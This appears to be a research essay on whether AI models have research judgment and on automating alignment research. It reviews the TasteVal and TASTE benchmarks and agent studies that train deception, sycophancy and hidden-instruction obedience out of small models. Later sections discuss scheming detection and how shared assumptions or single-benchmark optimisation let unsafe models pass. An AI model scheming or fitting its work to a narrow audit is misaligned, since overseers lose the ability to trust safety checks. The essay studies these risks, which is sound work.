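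However, a second researcher would also tend to win where the first had gone wrong and lose where the first had done well. Without a second researcher's score on both sets, we cannot tell whether the models were better or worse judges than the researchers. The test is better evidence that tactical judgment improved quickly between November and April, when the length of tasks models could finish was also growing quickly.

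### Choosing a whole series of experiments

*TasteVal*, from October 2026, makes a better comparison with humans. Jaffe and Sherburn had people and models design experiments under the same conditions, with Claude Opus 4.8 doing all the coding. Each person or model had 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor to get the best possible score on a problem in AI research, such as choosing training data.

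Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before attempting a problem. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours.

GPT-4, from 2023, had an estimated multiplier of 0.03, so an expert could match 40 hours of its work in just over one hour. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months afterwards (95% confidence interval for the later figure: 1.7 to 5 months).

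A second measure shows no such break. It compares only final scores, regardless of computing time, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1. By this measure, models' performance doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period.

The two trends can both hold, because a small improvement in the final score can take a lot of computing time. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that reaches that 90% after 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5, since the expert got there in half the time. A newer model that matches the expert's final score in the same 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier has doubled even though the final score has risen by only a ninth. Some of the acceleration since December 2025 may therefore come from models reaching scores that experts can improve only slowly,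 rather than from a sudden jump in judgment.

The problems also suited the models because each had a fast and accurate score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance. Models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

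### One standard for every skill

The table gives the approximate date at which public evidence first showed models matching or beating skilled people.

| Skill | Date |
|---|---|
| Finding published solutions to a stated problem | October 2025 |
| Choosing a next step where a researcher had gone wrong | November 2025 (a tie) |
| Speeding up code towards a fixed goal | Between May 2025 and April 2026 |
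| Designing a series of experiments on a given problem | By October 2026 |
| Choosing goals | Not by June 2026 |

By this standard, the skills closest to reading came early, execution came next, and the most strategic skill is last. But several of the dates are close together, and they depend as much on when someone ran a test as on when models acquired a skill. Public evidence may also lag behind what the companies know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

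The last row is based on Anthropic's statement that large gaps remained between Claude and people in choosing goals. More recent evidence on how the companies use their models is consistent with that statement. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude directs 26% of its AI research and development, with people mainly supervising. The share had been below 1% in February, and Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy in August, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). These ratings are rough because a Claude model assigned them.

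In September 2026, people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That share is weak evidence about the agents' ability. A decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and a company may leave decisions to people because it does not yet trust a model with them.

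Direct tests of choosing between projects also favoured people. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reported that the model Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of AI safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among people. Evidence is mixed on whether models find broad choices harder than detailed ones. Hall and Myers's comparison with Snyder fits that pattern, but the agents that Zhong and colleagues tested came closer to people on broad directions than on concrete approaches.

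### Whether breadth explains the timing

Models had already been trained on an enormous amount of text by 2023. If breadth were enough for good judgment, GPT-4 should have chosen experiments reasonably well, but its multiplier was 0.03. Most of the improvement came later, when developers were training models to reason at length and to work as agents on long tasks. The timing suggests that this later training produced the judgment, but nobody appears to have tested this by training models with the same reasoning ability on different amounts of text.

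The timing fits only loosely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in general AI progress to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. The break in *TasteVal* came about 20 months later, with the release of GPT-5.2. Faster general progress cannot fully explain the break either. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points gained on Epoch AI's index of general capability before the break, and with every 4.6 points afterwards. The difference might come from training on long agentic tasks, or from the way the multiplier exaggerates small gains near an expert's level.

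Jaffe and Sherburn provide more direct evidence for reasoning by comparing one model at different levels of effort. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as it spent more effort thinking, although its training data stayed the same. At the highest setting, the model had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what result would make it stop. It also searched the literature much more widely, so some of the benefit may have come from breadth. The gain from this setting was 1.38 times, with an interval that includes no gain.

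More reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 predict which journals had accepted a paper. This may be because a model sorting pitches has no new evidence to reason about, while an agent choosing experiments can reason about results from its earlier runs.

Models seem to have improved more gradually at forecasting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. If better forecasts from wide reading had caused the rapid gains since December 2025, progress in forecasting should probably have sped up too.

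Breadth may still have been necessary. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and none contained a component absent from the literature. Most of the submissions from runs with a multiplier above 0.5 combined published components, as did 72% of the experts' solutions. A model needs to know many components to combine them well, and reasoning and practice may have taught it which combinations to try. Breadth has also grown since 2023, as developers trained models on newer text and gave them better search tools, so it was not constant while reasoning improved.

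If this account is right, better reasoning and more practice on long tasks should improve judgment and execution together, and neither should stay far ahead of the other for long. The exception would be judgments that need only good memory and search, such as checking whether the chemist's coating already exists.

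## How far the advantage extends to AI alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has a much shorter record than battery chemistry and less agreement about what counts as success. Battery chemists have decades of papers to draw on and can see whether a coating cracks. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that there are few examples of good work for a model to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Those experts also disagree about which existing work is good.

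Many of the field's questions also concern systems that do not exist yet. Suppose somebody proposes a test for whether a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can run the test on today's models, but they must judge whether it would work on a much more capable one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely find out by deploying a dangerous model and watching what it does. A model could know every published result and still have no record of how such judgments turned out. Small models could learn to predict citations and experimental results because they had records of outcomes.

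Some alignment research avoids these problems. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work: improving a metric, such as how often a chatbot flatters its user; ordinary experimental science; and conceptual work, which people can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. Conceptual work depends most on judgment.

### Thin literature in economics

Nobody seems to have tested whether the small size of the alignment literature makes models bad at judging alignment research. The closest evidence comes from economics. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) asked whether AI agents write better papers on topics that economists have already studied heavily. The papers came from a University of Zurich project in which agents write complete studies of economic policies. A Gemini model then compares pairs of papers, including some human-written papers from top journals, and the results determine each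 paper's rating.

To measure how crowded the literature around a paper was, Zampa placed its abstract among about 1.67 million other economics abstracts and found the 100 most similar. If s is the similarity between the paper and one of these neighbours, with 1 meaning identical, the paper's support score is the average over all 100 of

exp((s − 1)/τ),

where τ sets how quickly a neighbour's weight falls as it becomes less similar. With τ = 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37 and one with 0.7 counts for only 0.05, so a high score requires many close neighbours.

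Among 928 AI papers, each standard deviation of extra support was associated with a gain of 45 points (95% confidence interval: 7 to 83) on Elo, the rating scale best known from chess. On the usual scale, 45 points would raise a paper's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 56%. Among the 41 human papers, the gain was 11 points (−34 to 56). Zampa argues that a judge who preferred familiar topics should have favoured familiar human papers too, so at least part of the effect probably comes from the agents' own work.

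That argument is weak, because the interval for human papers includes 45. A direct comparison of the two groups found a clear difference on one of the tournament's two rating systems but not on the other, Elo. The effect is also small compared with the 480-point gap between the average human and AI papers. And the ratings reflect both what the agents chose to study and how well they carried out their studies. Zampa's result gives some reason to expect models to do worse in a young field, but we can't use it to estimate how much worse, because even a little-studied area of economics can use the discipline's established methods.

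### How TASTE tests judgment of safety proposals

TASTE, the benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, tests judgment of AI safety research directly. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test did not cover. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question, and automated filters, with some human review, cut each set to three.

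Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance. After discussion, when a researcher reported strong confidence, those in the other pair agreed 68% of the time.

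For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only clear preferences, where one strongly confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. They also let each proposal appear in at most ten pairs. Of the 92 remaining pairs, 74 compared proposals written for different questions and 18 compared proposals written for the same question.

Baig and colleagues estimated human performance from the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who supplied the answer. These scores favoured the same proposal as the answer 77% of the time. Other ways of applying the ten-appearance limit gave between 70% and 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

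### What the scores show

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. The table shows the best two, the worst, and two that were near the frontier on other tasks. The overall scores average runs with and without the original questions shown. The models' scores in the last two columns come only from runs with the questions shown.

| Judge | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) |
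|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% |

Each model's overall score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If all 19 models had guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%, so Fable 5's lead is not strong evidence of skill. Its improvement from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort reasoning is better evidence. But Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when the team asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction of a particular researcher's, so the order of the models depends partly on how the question is worded. TASTE is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2026 trailed experienced researchers, but it doesn't reliably show which model was best.

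Part of the shortfall seems to come from models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The instructions told both researchers and models not to dwell on this, but it drove the models' choices in about 42% of same-question pairs, according to another model that read their explanations. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs rose by an average of 17 points. This figure is rough because there were only 18 pairs. The problem still matters in practice, since a research leader often needs to choose between several answers to one question.

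Fable 5's 69% on different questions is close to the researchers' 76%, but it scored only 61% on the same pairs when the questions were hidden. The answers also mostly reflect the taste of two researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92. Nobody has carried out the projects, so a model that disagreed with those two could sometimes have been right.

### Where breadth would have helped

The researchers' discussions give some idea of how much wider reading could improve judgment in this field. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 9%, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work, the problem that breadth solves best. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal. Reading can inform but not settle two other kinds of disagreement. Differing expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave accounted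 for 23%, and differing views on how much weight to give importance, novelty and practicality accounted for 21%.

The models made poor use of what they knew. When Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers correlated with the researchers' overall preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. Yet the models' own preferences were almost unrelated to these novelty ratings. They instead followed the models' importance ratings, which matched the researchers' preferences only weakly (0.07 to 0.23). The models seem to have learned from the literature which ideas were new but gave this little weight. A laboratory might get better advice by asking about novelty separately, though this needs checking on new pairs first.

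In December 2025 the team also entered AI proposals in a real selection round for the same fellowship. It had an earlier system write 40 proposals, then picked the best two and submitted them. The selectors did not notice that an AI had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Two proposals are far too few for a general conclusion, but people had already picked the mid-ranked one as among the best of 40.

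### Picking the best of 16 proposals

A judge that is right 60% of the time can still be unreliable at picking the best of many options. Suppose a laboratory puts 16 proposals through a knockout tournament, so the best one has to win four rounds. If the judge prefers it with probability p in every round, and the rounds are independent, it wins the tournament with probability p^4.

| Chance of winning each round | Chance that the best proposal wins the tournament |
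|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% |
| 60% (Fable 5 on all pairs) | 13% |
| 69% (Fable 5 on different questions) | 23% |
| 77% (researchers) | 35% |

Even the researchers would usually eliminate the best proposal, though the winner might still be good. The model is more useful for making a shortlist. If it judges only the first two rounds and people choose among the last four proposals, the best one will be among them 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

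The rounds would probably not be independent. A judge that undervalues a proposal because of its topic will tend to do so against every opponent. In the extreme case, the best proposal would win every round in 60% of tournaments and lose the other 40% however often they were rerun. Fable 5 may be closer to this case, since its stated probabilities changed by only about 4 percentage points on average when the team repeated a question. On the other hand, TASTE left out close contests, and a real tournament would include some, so accuracy per round could be lower than in the table.

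### What measurable goals make possible

Automated researchers do much better when a computer can score their ideas. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described agents running Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models. The misbehaviour included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

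Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model and received a score. The score on each of several benchmarks was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed none of the gap on any one benchmark scored zero overall. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

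For all ten problems, the top method improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

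The comparison was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. On three problems, no human idea both improved the overall score and preserved the model's abilities, though some might have needed only a small correction. Each winning AI method was also the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, but they take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

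In a fairer test, 30 teams of agents started from a human idea and another 30 chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Fast scoring seems to have made the initial choice of method much less important, as with the agents that studied how to train strong models from weak ones.

Choosing what to measure still mattered a lot. When agents working on hidden instructions had only one benchmark to improve, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another. A person who had chosen only the first benchmark would have seen an excellent score, but the model would have been no safer.

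Some evidence also suggests that reading helped. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29%. Cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so the survey's apparent effect could be due to chance.

### Who chooses and who carries out

Many plans for aligning very powerful AI depend on current models helping to align their successors. In one early trial by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a broad audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on this audit, so the trial provides little evidence about faults that the audit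 missed.

Whether models develop good research judgment before they can carry out projects affects how to organise alignment research. If judgment comes first, models can advise while people carry out the projects. A model might warn that a proposed test repeats an old one, and the people running the experiments could notice when its advice was wrong. However, the number of people available would limit progress.

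If judgment is the last research skill AI acquires, people will have to choose directions for automated researchers. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation much like this, in which agents improve safety measures while people set the targets and weigh the evidence. Good human judgment then becomes scarce, because a few people have to direct and check far more research. At a later stage, agents would propose whole new approaches and people would act more like a funding body. TASTE suggests that the models of mid-2026 were not ready to propose such approaches.

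Neither order fits every part of the work. A model can already check for earlier research, and it can search for a method once people have chosen a good set of measures. The decision most worth leaving to people is which measures would reveal that a model is unsafe, because the agents' success depends on that choice and no benchmark can score it.

### Many projects making the same mistake

Generic judgment becomes more dangerous when one model guides many projects. In the work by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for sycophancy followed the same approach from the literature, and 95% of those for power-seeking used the same general kind of training. On jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), starting five agents from five different human ideas increased variety only briefly. At first, their attempts were as varied as if they had been split equally among 3.7 kinds of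 method. After about 20 methods, they were no more varied than those of teams that had started from one idea, and the equivalent number of kinds later fell to about 1.3.

The narrowing did no obvious harm there, because a bad approach would have shown up in the scores. It could do much more harm to an overall judgment of whether a model is safe. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, and ten studies find no sign of it. Each study would miss a scheming model half the time and would never flag a model that isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the probability that the laboratory's model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

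Now suppose that all ten studies depend on one assumption about how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the assumption is false. If it is false, every study would miss the scheming. The probability is then about 9%, roughly 90 times as high, although the ten results look the same. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and that a large volume of AI research would make these links between studies hard to spot. Having agents from different developers choose the studies might help, but developers train their models on much of the same literature.

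### Whether models will repeat the field's bad ideas

A model that learns alignment from its literature may also learn the literature's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. A model trained on their papers would probably have recommended more research on the aether. Alignment researchers could be making a similar mistake now. Training a model on their approval could make the problem worse, because the remaining errors would be the ones that reviewers tend to miss.

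One reply is that people learn from the same literature and make the same mistakes. A model has at least read the critics too, including those from other fields. So models start out no worse than people, but training for approval would still make their errors harder to find.

A stronger reply is that experiments can correct errors learned from reading. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments failed to detect it and Einstein offered a better theory. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also switched from one common training method to another on two problems, after the second scored better. Carlsmith therefore favours automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to test ways of checking conceptual work. Carlsmith adds that other sciences face many of the same difficulties in evaluating AI research, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve them.

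A reader of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, objected that work on making AI more capable eventually faces an objective test, such as revenue, while people can assess alignment only with their own fallible judgment. Developers can usually recover from a failed attempt at a more capable model, but they may not get a second chance after releasing a dangerous one. Researchers can correct many bad ideas by experimenting on current models, but not a mistaken belief about how a far more capable model will differ.

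Some of this judgment can be tested before anyone relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects too recent to be in their training data, then comparing how agents and people would continue them. They also suggest testing methods of checking AI research on questions that only specialists can answer, to see whether the methods help non-specialists reach the right answer. Such tests would show whether a model can choose well when its supervisors know less than it does, as long as somebody else knows the answer.
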